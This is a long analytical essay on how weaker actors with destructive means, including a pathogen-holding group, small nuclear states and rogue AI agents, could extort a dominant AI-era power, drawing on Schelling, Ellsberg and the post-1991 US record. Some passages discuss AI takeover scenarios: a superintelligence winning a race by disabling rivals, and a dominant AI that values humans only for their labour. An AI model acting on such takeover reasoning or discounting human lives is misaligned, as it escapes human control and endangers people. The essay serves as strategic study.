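# Extortion of a dominant AI power by weaker actors with destructive capabilities

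## What a near-unipolar world is, and what counts as extortion

Extortion is demanding a concession by threatening harm that one would otherwise have no reason to inflict. The stronger party usually extorts the weaker, but the reverse can also happen. Suppose one country leads all others in artificial intelligence (AI), and in the military and economic strength that AI brings, by so much that no army could resist it. A group of forty people has a pathogen that could kill millions, and threatens to release it unless the country frees the group's imprisoned founder within a week. The country knows where the group's laboratory is and could destroy it within the hour, but it does not know whether the group keeps more of the pathogen in another city.

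The country might well give in despite its strength. Other weak actors could put it in a similar position: a hostile state with a few nuclear weapons, people using an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), or a rogue AI agent (one that acts and sustains itself outside any human operator's control). Few authors have written about exactly this situation. Most of the relevant material comes from game theory, the record of the United States as sole superpower, and current work on AI security.

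### From one strong leader to total control

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro defines a unipole as a great power with no competitor. His example is the United States after the Cold War, which accounted for close to half of the world's military spending when he wrote. Other states still have considerable freedom to follow their own policies, especially on matters they care about more than the unipole does. If the unipole became powerful enough to control the external behaviour of every other state, it would be a hegemon, and Monteiro's theory of why unipolar systems produce wars would no longer apply.

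Monteiro then sorts the remaining states by whether they can deter the unipole, which requires a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He counts every nuclear-armed state as able to do so. North Korea is therefore in the same class as China, while Japan, though far richer than North Korea, is in the lower class with Niue, a tiny Pacific state. This is the most useful part of his scheme for studying threats, because it ranks a poor country with one terrible weapon above a rich country without it. The scheme covers only states, so it leaves out groups like the forty people in the laboratory, who might still threaten a hegemon that controlled every government's foreign policy.

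The far end of the range is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). That body can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

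Writers on AI often discuss the step just before that, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to secure the outcomes it wants and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) add the condition that the holder must bring the expected harm from retaliation below what it would find unacceptably disastrous. They doubt that anyone will meet the technical requirements.

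Their condition sets the upper limit of a near-unipolar world, in which one dominant power does not control everyone else and some of the others can still hurt it badly. If the forty people could do unacceptable damage in reply to an attack, the country lacks a decisive strategic advantage, however good its AI. Such a position is easy to imagine because, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes, dominating others may be much harder than threatening destruction, since the dominant party may have to withstand every existing and future attack. Some definitions of decisive strategic advantage obscure this vulnerability. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether an actor can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues. A power could pass that test and still be exposed to a pathogen made years earlier,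 although Pimpale adds that a power can still be deterred if its advantage leaves retaliation possible.

Weak actors can thus extort a strong power only if its control is incomplete. The threatener, or at least something the threatener holds, must stay out of the power's reach long enough for the threatener to make a demand and carry out the threat. A power with full control would find the weapon or prevent its use. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition of a singleton still leaves room for some extortion, because it covers threats to the singleton's existence and supremacy, and a bank robber with hostages threatens neither. A singleton that allowed its inhabitants as much independence as a liberal democracy does, which Bostrom explicitly permits, might still receive ransom demands, but these would be police matters. Threats against whole cities or the power's own survival belong to the near-unipolar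 world.

### Who the dominant power might be

The most familiar candidate for the dominant power is a state using AI. Patell and Guest see some chance that the United States will acquire AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries do, partly because a small lead might compound into a large one.

A company could also hold the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) describes the AI developer Anthropic as increasingly central to American national security. In April 2026 the company withheld a model, Mythos Preview, that could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people believed to be highly secure. But a company has no army and is subject to a state's laws, so it would probably not keep sole control of its lead for long. Patell and Guest point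 out that the government might buy the capabilities or draw closer to the firms, and that foreign rivals may assume such ties even where they are weak. When a Google DeepMind program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took the result as a sign of American state power. A threatener who reasons the same way would send its demand to the US government rather than to the company.

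The dominant power might also be an AI system. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define a unipolar outcome as a future shaped by a single superintelligence, without assuming that it serves human beings. They argue that if one in ten such systems shared human values, a unipolar outcome would make humanity's future depend on a single system with a ten per cent chance of sharing them.

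What a threatener can take hostage depends on whether an AI system serves humans. A pathogen could be used to extort a state, and equally an AI system that cares about people. It would work against an AI system indifferent to people only as long as that system needed humans, for instance to run its power stations. Threatening the system's chips and electricity would be more effective.

### Why the question comes up now

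In 2026 the prospect of AI that improves itself moved from specialist debate into public argument. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) credits a series of incidents and stark warnings from researchers. In September, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning by AI pioneers about a rapid "intelligence explosion". In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Early in the year, one forecaster in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median date for a fully automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and a colleague's forecast had moved by a similar amount.

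Fast self-improvement matters because the first to achieve it might pull away from everyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this into a simple model of two AI systems, one of which starts later. Let AT be the time the leader needs to plan and execute a disabling attack, DT the time the follower needs to build a defence, and LT the follower's lag. The leader ends up alone if

AT < LT + DT.

A long lag therefore favours a single winner even where defence is quick. With averages of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain in the model. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, its probability drops to about 0.3 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values. The model also distinguishes only whether a follower is permanently disempowered, whereas a near-unipolar world contains followers who have lost the race but can still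 do terrible damage.

Dominance is a hypothesis, because one power may never gain a large lead, or may gain one and lose it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND that treats the path to superintelligence as so uncertain that the United States should pay to keep its options open. The hypothesis is still worth exploring because people may overestimate how peaceful a world with one dominant power would be. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a single dominant actor would at first sight make conflict less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance", but immediately doubts that it is so simple. The example of the forty people with the pathogen is one reason to share his doubt.

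### Threats, commitments and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished two uses of a threat. Deterrence aims to keep someone from acting. If I park my car across your road, you must decide whether to collide with it, and I need only wait. Compellence aims to make someone act. If you want me to move the car, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, and leave me just enough time to get out of the way. Compellence is harder because the threatener has to move first, set a deadline, and specify how much compliance is enough. The group is attempting compellence when it demands that a prisoner be freed. Deterrence can also work by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail. A country that vaccinates its population against the pathogen has deterred the group in this sense without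 threatening anyone.

Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that a threat or promise will be carried out. Schelling's example comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police every day with one hand on a detonator in his pocket. The police don't dare seize him because they believe he would blow himself up along with them, and he says the bomb would not protect him without that belief. Most threateners find it harder to be believed. Daniel Ellsberg observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that carrying out a threat is usually damaging to the threatener or even irrational, which gives the threat a built-in implausibility.

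One remedy is commitment, a step that binds an actor to a later action it might otherwise not take. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an advancing enemy must expect a fight. Commitment also has honest uses, such as assuring a partner who would otherwise have no reason to trust a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI agents acquire the means to bind themselves to cooperation, they may also acquire the means to make credible threats.

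A threat also needs an assurance that whoever complies will be spared. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that standing still will prevent the shot. Reid Pauly argues in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), that what a coercer does to make the threat believable tends to make the assurance less believable. This problem is severe for the group with the pathogen. Every vial it prepares makes the release more believable, but also makes it harder to believe that freeing the founder will end the matter, because the group will still have the vials afterwards.

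### Extortion or self-protection

Tobias Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, gives a small example of extortion. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The possible results, as gains and losses from where the two began, are these:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
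| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | −500 | −10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | 0 | 0 |

Stuart Armstrong's *extortion and trade negotiations* states the conditions for extortion, and Alice meets all of them. Her best outcome is for Bob to pay, which leaves him worse off than if she had made no threat. Pressing the button would leave Alice worse off than holding back, so she is making a true threat and not simply stating a plan. Pressing it would also leave Bob worse off than if she had never threatened him. This last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining, since a buyer who carries out a threat to walk away from a sale only leaves the seller where he started.

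Each comparison depends on the first row, which Armstrong calls the default. Suppose now that Bob is about to steal $1,000 from Alice, and she threatens to press the button if he does. If the default is what was going to happen, Bob starts with a gain of $1,000 and Alice with a loss of $1,000. The four conditions hold again, because Bob's restraint is Alice's best outcome, it leaves him poorer than the theft would, and pressing the button would cost them both. Alice's threat therefore meets the conditions for extortion, even though she is trying to prevent a theft.

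Philosophers know the difficulty from Robert Nozick's work on coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes Nozick's two baselines: the statistical one, what would normally happen, and the moral one, what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does him a service. This is an offer if judged by the statistical baseline but a threat if judged by the moral one. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave prefers the moral one, the proposal is a threat. Critics have objected to giving that preference so much weight. States pose a further problem because they often threaten each other at the same time, and each can pick the baseline that makes it the victim.

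In real crises, the two sides can disagree about what the default is. According to Armstrong, the Americans in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought it normal for a country to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds blackmail on both sides of the dispute over North Korea's nuclear weapons. Washington threatens Pyongyang to make it give them up, and Pyongyang threatens a war that would spill over to its neighbours. A government that fears an invasion will call its arsenal self-protection, while a power that regards disarmament as normal will call the same arsenal an instrument of extortion.

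No definition removes the dispute. Baumann considers defining the default as what each party would do if it cared only about its own interests, but notes that a law against leaving people to drown would then count as extortion of the selfish. A more useful rule takes the default to be what each side would have if the other left it alone. By that rule, Alice extorts Bob in the first story and protects herself in the second, and a state that threatens to fight back if invaded extorts no one. Applying the rule still requires facts that the parties may dispute. The forty people would say that the country did not leave them alone, because it locked up their founder. Whether their demand is extortion or a brutal attempt to undo a wrong depends partly on why he is in prison.

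## How a weak actor's threat gains force against a strong one

The country has a week to decide whether to free the founder from prison. Its army is little help with the decision, which depends on how bad his release would be for the country, how much damage the pathogen would do, and how likely the forty people are to use it if the country refuses. Game theorists combine these quantities in a simple model.

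### The demand and the damage

The threatener makes a demand, which the target either meets or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong draws this sequence as a tree in *extortion and trade negotiations*, and Ellsberg presents the same choices as a payoff matrix in his lecture on blackmail.

Suppose that the dominant power would lose 30 by meeting the demand and 1,000 if the threat were carried out. The units could be billions of dollars, if one puts a dollar value on lives. Suppose also that the threatener would gain 30 from the concession and lose 200 by carrying out the threat, mainly because the power would retaliate.

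| Outcome | Dominant power | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Power pays | −30 | +30 |
| Power refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −1,000 | −200 |
| Power refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

A power that pays loses 30 for certain. If it refuses, and p is the chance that the threatener then carries out the threat, it loses 1,000p on average. Paying is therefore cheaper when

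1,000p > 30, that is, when p > 3%.

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It equals the loss from meeting the demand divided by the damage threatened. If the power sees a 5 per cent chance that the threat will be carried out, its expected loss from refusing is 50, and a power that considers only this encounter will comply even though it thinks the threatener is almost certainly bluffing.

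Schelling (1980) derives the same threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He gives the target a payoff of 1 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, 0 if it complies, and −X if it is punished, and finds that the threat works once the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). Compared with defying the threat unpunished, the target loses 1 by complying and 1 + X by being punished, so the threshold is again the demand divided by the damage. In the example, X is about 32.

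However strong a coercer is, it can fail if it misjudges the target's critical risk. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) compared the American threats that worked against the Soviet Union in 1962 with those that failed against North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. The Soviets could take their missiles out of Cuba without endangering their regime, and public support made President Kennedy's ultimatum believable. North Vietnam's leaders saw their war as a vital struggle, so their critical risk was high, and they would have considered yielding only if they were very sure of terrible punishment. They could also see that American voters had little enthusiasm for a large war in Asia, so the risk they perceived was low. The forty people have an easier task, because releasing one prisoner endangers nothing vital to the country.

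They could ask for more than a prisoner. At a 5 per cent chance of execution, the power would rather concede anything it values at less than 50 than refuse, but the threatener does not know that limit. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* treats this as an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Larger demands bring more if they succeed but are more likely to fail. The model predicts that militarily powerful coercers will be tempted to make riskier demands, so they may not win without a fight any more often than weaker ones do. It fits a small group with a pathogen only loosely, because it assumes that a refusal always leads to war, which a strong coercer might win. Still, it gives a reason why a weak threatener with a modest demand might do better than its weakness suggests.

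### Why strength does not cancel the threat

The critical risk does not depend on the strength of either side's army. Schelling explains why in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Opposing armies can block each other, but hurting one side does not reduce the other's pain. If the country destroys the group's laboratory the day after a release, it punishes the culprits but has just as many dead. Schelling's example is the war in Algeria, where French troops kept trying to turn a contest in causing pain into a contest of strength, but could not protect people from nationalists who lived among them.

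Growing stronger can make the problem worse, because a power with more people and cities has more to lose, while the loss from freeing one prisoner stays the same. If the damage rises to 2,000 and the loss from meeting the demand stays at 30, the critical risk falls to 1.5 per cent.

Strength does make a threatener less likely to carry out a threat, because one who expects retaliation has more reason to back down. But retaliating may also harm the strong power. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has a button that costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, Alice's button effectively costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000.

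Retaliation also has to work almost every time. If it would deter 95 per cent of threateners from carrying out their threats, the power still faces a 5 per cent chance of attack and does better to meet the demand. To make refusal the better choice, retaliation alone would have to deter more than 97 per cent. Defences might reduce the remaining risk enough for the power to refuse. In the example, a defence that stopped half of all attacks would lower the risk from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

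### The threatener's own problem

Once the power has refused, the threatener loses 200 if it carries out the threat and nothing if it backs down. A threatener that cares only about what happens from then on will back down. A power that knows this will refuse, and a threatener that foresees the refusal will not make the demand. On this reasoning, extortion never happens, and the chance that a threat is carried out is zero.

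People do pay, however. Tim Harford's *The art of blackmail* (2013) recounts how, in December 1958, an elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter and handed the teller a note saying it was acid. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, so the teller could reasonably have refused, but he gave her a bagful of money. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, her glass contained tap water.

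The critical risk explains the teller's choice. The money belonged to the bank, so handing it over cost him almost nothing, and even a tiny chance of acid in the face was enough to make him comply. That chance was also hard to dismiss because robbing a bank is unusual behaviour for an elderly woman. Banks responded with locks and alarms that their staff could not override. A government can be in the teller's position if the official who decides would be blamed for a catastrophe but would lose nothing by conceding.

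So the threatener needs the target to see a small chance of execution, and it also has reasons of its own to keep that chance small. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the power will refuse whatever the threatener does, perhaps because it never receives the message. If the threatener has bound itself to certain execution, its average result is

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 = −16,

so the threat is not worth making. If it has bound itself to a 5 per cent chance of execution, the result is

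0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 = 22.

Schelling calls this a fractional threat. Under his assumptions, the best one is only just above the critical risk, because a larger one makes failure more dangerous without making success more likely. He admits that this depends on the size of the threat not affecting its chance of failure. Some burglars, for example, might ignore a small chance of prison but not a large one. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) make a similar point about brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of disaster. Although a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, the possibility of error or accident is a reason to use the smallest threat that works.

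Fractional threats also weaken an argument that retaliation makes extortion impractical. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if three conditions hold: the threatener has more to gain than to lose, the damage is more than twice the cost of the demand, and carrying out the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. The example fails the first condition because the threatener stands to gain 30 and lose 200. But if the threatener can bind itself to a lottery that decides whether it carries out the threat, its expected loss from a refusal shrinks along with the expected damage. All three conditions hold when the chance of carrying out the threat is between 6 and 15 per cent.

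### Ways to make the threat believable

With an automatic trigger, the group no longer has to decide whether to carry out its threat after the country refuses. The group could connect its canisters to a timer that opens them unless someone enters a code every day. During the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". But according to Schelling, opponents expect whoever built the device to find a way to give them one more chance. To prove that the timer has no override, the group would have to let an expert examine it, which might help the country disable it. A timer with no override is also dangerous to the group, because it would open the canisters if the member with the code fell ill, even if the country had agreed to the demand.

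A threatener can delegate the decision to someone more willing to act. Schelling mentions proposals to let American commanders in the field use nuclear weapons on their own authority, partly so that military boldness would replace, or appear to replace, civilian hesitation. A weak group could give its vials to its most fanatical member. This makes the threat of release more believable, but it weakens the assurance that the group will hold back if its target complies, because the fanatic may not stop when the leaders tell him to. In 1962 Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, while both governments were trying to avoid a war.

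Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" does not depend on anyone deciding to carry it out. He pictures two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance on the loose gravel until the other gives in. Pauly and McDermott object in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that a collision at sea or a false alarm does not launch missiles by itself, because a leader still has to choose to escalate. This objection is much weaker for a pathogen, because if a group keeps badly sealed vials in a crowded city, a leak can start an epidemic without anyone choosing it.

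The group faces that danger too. Schelling compares it to a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun, and who may crash before the hitchhiker understands what is happening. The risk of such an accident limits how large a threat is worth making. In the example, if the chance of an accidental release during the talks were half the chance of a release after a refusal, no threat above about 26 per cent would benefit the group. Real leaders may accept far more risk than is optimal in theory. Many of Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis thought the chance of nuclear war was around one in three, according to Ellsberg. A model by Dixit and colleagues suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink of nuclear war.

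A reputation for irrationality makes the target doubt that the threatener will weigh the consequences, and it can also protect the threatener from counterthreats. Schelling recalls the difficulty of threatening Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister in the early 1950s, who reportedly wore pyjamas and wept, so that British and American diplomats could not tell whether he understood what they were saying. But someone who seems too irrational to fear retaliation may also seem too irrational to keep a bargain. Pauly and McDermott argue that ordinary people also sometimes act out of anger, humiliation or a desire for revenge, even against their own interests. That possibility may be enough to worry a target that needs to be 97 per cent sure of the threatener's self-control.

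Ellsberg's lecture adds the forfeit, something valuable that the threatener will lose if it backs down. The group's leader might swear in public to release the pathogen, knowing that his followers would desert him if he broke his word. If their desertion would be a loss of more than 200 to him, he would do better to carry out the threat. But the country may doubt that they would leave, or may offer him an excuse that they would accept.

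### Why bargaining fails

If the country refuses to pay and the group releases the pathogen, both are worse off than if the country had paid. War raises the same puzzle. Fighting is costly, so there should normally be a settlement that both sides would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational leaders miss such settlements mainly because they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or because they cannot commit to keeping the agreement. Fearon finds a third explanation, that some issues do not allow compromise, less convincing because the parties can usually add something else to the deal. For example, the country cannot free half a prisoner, but it could move him to house arrest and pay the group to make up the difference.

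Private information matters because the threatener knows its weapon and its willingness to use it, while the power has to guess at both. If the true chance of execution is 5 per cent and the power puts it at 2, the power refuses, and in one case out of twenty it suffers the full damage. A determined threatener can't correct the mistake just by talking, because a bluffer can make the same claims. Stronger evidence would be more convincing, but Schelling points out that proving one has a potent weapon may help the enemy prepare a defence. A vial sent to the authorities, for example, would let them start work on a vaccine.

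The target also has reasons to mislead. In 1939, while demanding territory from Finland, Soviet negotiators repeatedly pointed at a map and asked whether the Finns might give up this or that island. The Finns realised that the questions were meant to find out how little they would settle for, and did not cooperate. According to Sechser, perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed, and Finland lost more land than Stalin had first demanded.

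The commitment problem appears after payment, when the group still has its vials and can ask for money next month. Suppose that after every payment there is a chance q of another demand for 30, and that a refusal settles the matter one way or the other. A power that always pays will then lose, on average,

30 / (1 − q).

If q is 40 per cent, this comes to 50, the same as the expected loss from refusing at once. If q is higher, the power does better to refuse the first demand, even though it would have paid if it had believed the demand was the last. The danger grows if the payments make the threatener stronger, for instance by funding a second laboratory. Other threateners may also learn from a payment that the power gives in to threats, which is a further reason to refuse.

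The country can buy the vials along with the promise only if the group trusts it to leave the group alone afterwards, because the vials are all that stops the country from arresting the group. Neither side can then make a promise that the other can rely on. A group that expects to die whatever it does may conclude that it has nothing more to lose by releasing the pathogen, and retaliation no longer deters it. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a critical risk for a similar decision, which is the probability a nuclear state must assign to an enemy attack before it does better to strike first.

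### What the dominant power cares about

The figure of 1,000 measures how much the power cares about the damage, so the same pathogen would have a different figure against a different target. Schelling notes that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but hurting requires a victim with something to lose. A driver who forces his way into traffic relies on other drivers valuing their cars or their limbs, so his threat doesn't work on an unmanned vehicle.

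If a dominant AI system needed people only for their work and would lose 20 from their deaths, it would refuse a demand for 30 even if it were certain that the group would release the pathogen. More actors can extort a power that cares about every human life. A dictator could threaten to starve his own subjects unless it paid him, and he might lose very little by carrying out the threat. The same threat would not work against a power that cared only about its own citizens. Armies have long used this kind of asymmetry. Genghis Khan made captive women, children and old men march ahead of his troops, which helped him only because the defenders cared what happened to the captives.

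A threat's force depends on the values of whoever decides how to respond. In 1940 Churchill worried that German bombs would make Londoners panic, but he saw the casualties as a loss of efficiency that would not compel him to give in. If a state let an AI system answer ransom demands, its vulnerability to extortion would depend on how much the system valued what was threatened. The system might value it more or less than the state's citizens do.

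Making a power indifferent to human life to protect it from blackmail would be foolish, because it would then have no reason to protect anyone. Hiding its values might help a little, since, as *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* points out, a threatener that does not know them cannot find the most effective threat. But a country that spends heavily on keeping its citizens alive can hardly hide that it cares about them. It is better protected when the threatener cares about the same things. For example, members of the group with families in the threatened city would have much more than 200 to lose.

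## The United States and hostile weaker states since 1991

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no equal, and it spent the following decades in dispute with far weaker states. No other period in history has come as close to having a single dominant power. American officials called several of these opponents "rogue states", usually meaning Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. No treaty defines the term. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought it back.

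Most of the record concerns American demands on weaker states. Weaker states have made fewer demands on the United States, and the most important came from North Korea and Iran. Both kinds of demand are relevant to extortion, because a weak state has to withstand a superpower's threats before it can achieve much with its own.

### Why a sole superpower fights weak states

Monteiro argues that a unipole that stays engaged in the world will keep going to war with minor powers. During the Cold War, a small state that feared one superpower could look to the other for protection. With only one great power left, such a state has nobody to turn to. The other nuclear-armed states are already safe, so they have reason to get along with the unipole, and few of them could send much help anyway. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz,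 complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

Most minor powers accept the unipole's wishes. A few resist, often because the unipole has allied itself with a neighbour they have quarrelled with, and because they value the existing order so little that they will take risks to change it. Such a state can't be sure what the unipole will do next, even if the unipole claims to want no change. It therefore arms itself, preferably with nuclear weapons that could survive a first attack. The unipole objects because such an arsenal would protect the regime more or less permanently and might lead the neighbours to build their own. The weak state will probably lose if it fights, but it will certainly lose the protection it wanted if it gives in. War can therefore follow even though both sides know who will win, and such a war gives every other resisting state a further reason to arm.

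Monteiro supports the argument with a count of wars between states since 1816:

| Period | Great powers | Years they spent at war | New wars per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 143 of 791 (18%) | 4.2% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 14 of 88 (16%) | 3.4% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 13 of 22 (59%) | 18.2% |

Wohlforth (2012), whose earlier case for a peaceful unipolar world was Monteiro's main target, replied that the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century, whether measured by wars, deaths or military spending relative to output. He called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'", and the war in Afghanistan alone does account for eleven of its thirteen years. Well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the long campaigns against insurgents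 in those two countries, and Wohlforth doubts that a theory about states can explain those campaigns. He had also held that unipolarity allowed the interventions but did not require them. If so, Washington could learn to avoid them.

Both could be right, because the world as a whole can become more peaceful while its strongest state fights more often. A dominant AI power would have to worry about its own wars as well as the world's total. But Monteiro's evidence for the mechanism is thin. It consists of four wars, and in at least one of them, the invasion of Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a minor power's search for security did little to cause the war.

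### Why weak states refuse

Todd Sechser, whose ultimatum model predicts that strong coercers will overreach, collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its conduct and backed the demand with a military threat. The threatening states were usually much stronger than their targets, but they still often failed. Phil Haun found the same for the United States in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015). In 30 crises with much weaker states from 1918 to 2003, the United States tried coercion in 23 and failed in 12 of those.

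Haun's main explanation is that the United States demanded too much. A government will give up a disputed province or hand over a suspect to avoid a ruinous war, but it will not agree to its own removal while it can still resist. He adds that Washington sometimes made demands it expected the other side to reject, because a rejected ultimatum helped to justify a war it already wanted. Some of the 12 cases counted as failures may therefore have given Washington the result it wanted.

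*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that strength itself can provoke resistance, because the weak state worries that each concession may bring another demand. A country that pays a group which keeps its vials has the same worry. Suppose the weak state would lose 10 by meeting a demand and 25 by fighting. Against a neighbour with limited reach, the chance of a further demand after each concession might be 40 per cent. A state that always concedes then loses about 17 on average, which is still less than it would lose by fighting. Against a superpower that can return at will, the chance might be 70 per cent. The average loss from conceding rises to about 33, so the weak state does better to fight, even if it expects to lose the war. The superpower could avoid the war by demanding less, to make up for the target's fear of looking weak. But it seldom knows how strong that fear is, so it tends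 to demand too much.

An AI power with a wider lead than the United States has had would probably have more trouble of this kind, because nobody could hold it to a promise to stop making demands. Its threats of retaliation would also deter less, because a government that expects the next demand to be for its removal has little reason to restrain itself.

These counts leave out the easiest successes, in which a small state quietly changes its policy because it can guess what Washington wants. Nobody issues a threat, so no dataset records the case. Strong states therefore have more power over weak ones than the failure rates suggest. The datasets also miss cases in which a superpower quietly avoids provoking a dangerous opponent.

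### What nuclear weapons protect and what they can extract

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, used Sechser's collection of threats to test whether nuclear weapons help states extort concessions. Nuclear-armed states got their way in about 20 per cent of attempts, and other states in about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences, such as conventional strength, the paper found no sign that nuclear weapons make a demand more likely to succeed. Their later book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), reached the same conclusion about territorial disputes.

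Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks, but argue that they are poor tools for seizing what an opponent refuses to hand over, and that the consequences of using them would far outweigh what is at stake in most disputes. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's earlier *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) had seemed to show that the weapons do help with extortion, because it found that nuclear-armed states tend to prevail in crises against opponents without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that a state can "win" a crisis by keeping what it had, so a count of victories mixes successful deterrence with successful extortion.

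Ellsberg's critical risk helps to explain the difference. Suppose that a dominant power would gain 30 by overthrowing a hostile regime and lose 1,000 if the regime fired its missiles in reply. It should hold back if it sees more than a 3 per cent chance of a launch, which is also the threshold for giving in to a demand worth 30. But a launch is more likely in response to an invasion, because a government that is about to fall has little left to lose by firing, while one whose demand has been refused would lose its army, its palaces and its leaders' lives. The same missiles can therefore be effective at deterring an invasion but not at extorting money.

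The statistics apply only partly to threats by weak actors. Most of the nuclear-armed states that made threats in the data were great powers, and the data end in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. They include almost nothing about poor, isolated nuclear states with a grievance against a superpower. Nuclear powers may also have made threats in harder disputes than other states did, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped.

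### North Korea

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The next year it unloaded spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* reports that military commanders told the president a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. North Korea could do most of this damage with ordinary artillery, much of it within range of Seoul, so it could deter an attack long before it had a usable bomb.

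The Agreed Framework of October 1994 settled the crisis for a time. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection. In return the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to making bombs, steps towards normal relations, and an assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The reactors were never finished. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

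Monteiro interprets the timing of North Korea's nuclear program as a response to American strategy. In this account, North Korea avoided openly rushing to build a bomb in the 1990s because that might have provoked a preventive war, then hurried to finish one after the United States turned to overthrowing hostile regimes in late 2001. The dates fit, though the enrichment accusations suggest that North Korea had been preserving the option of building a bomb before then.

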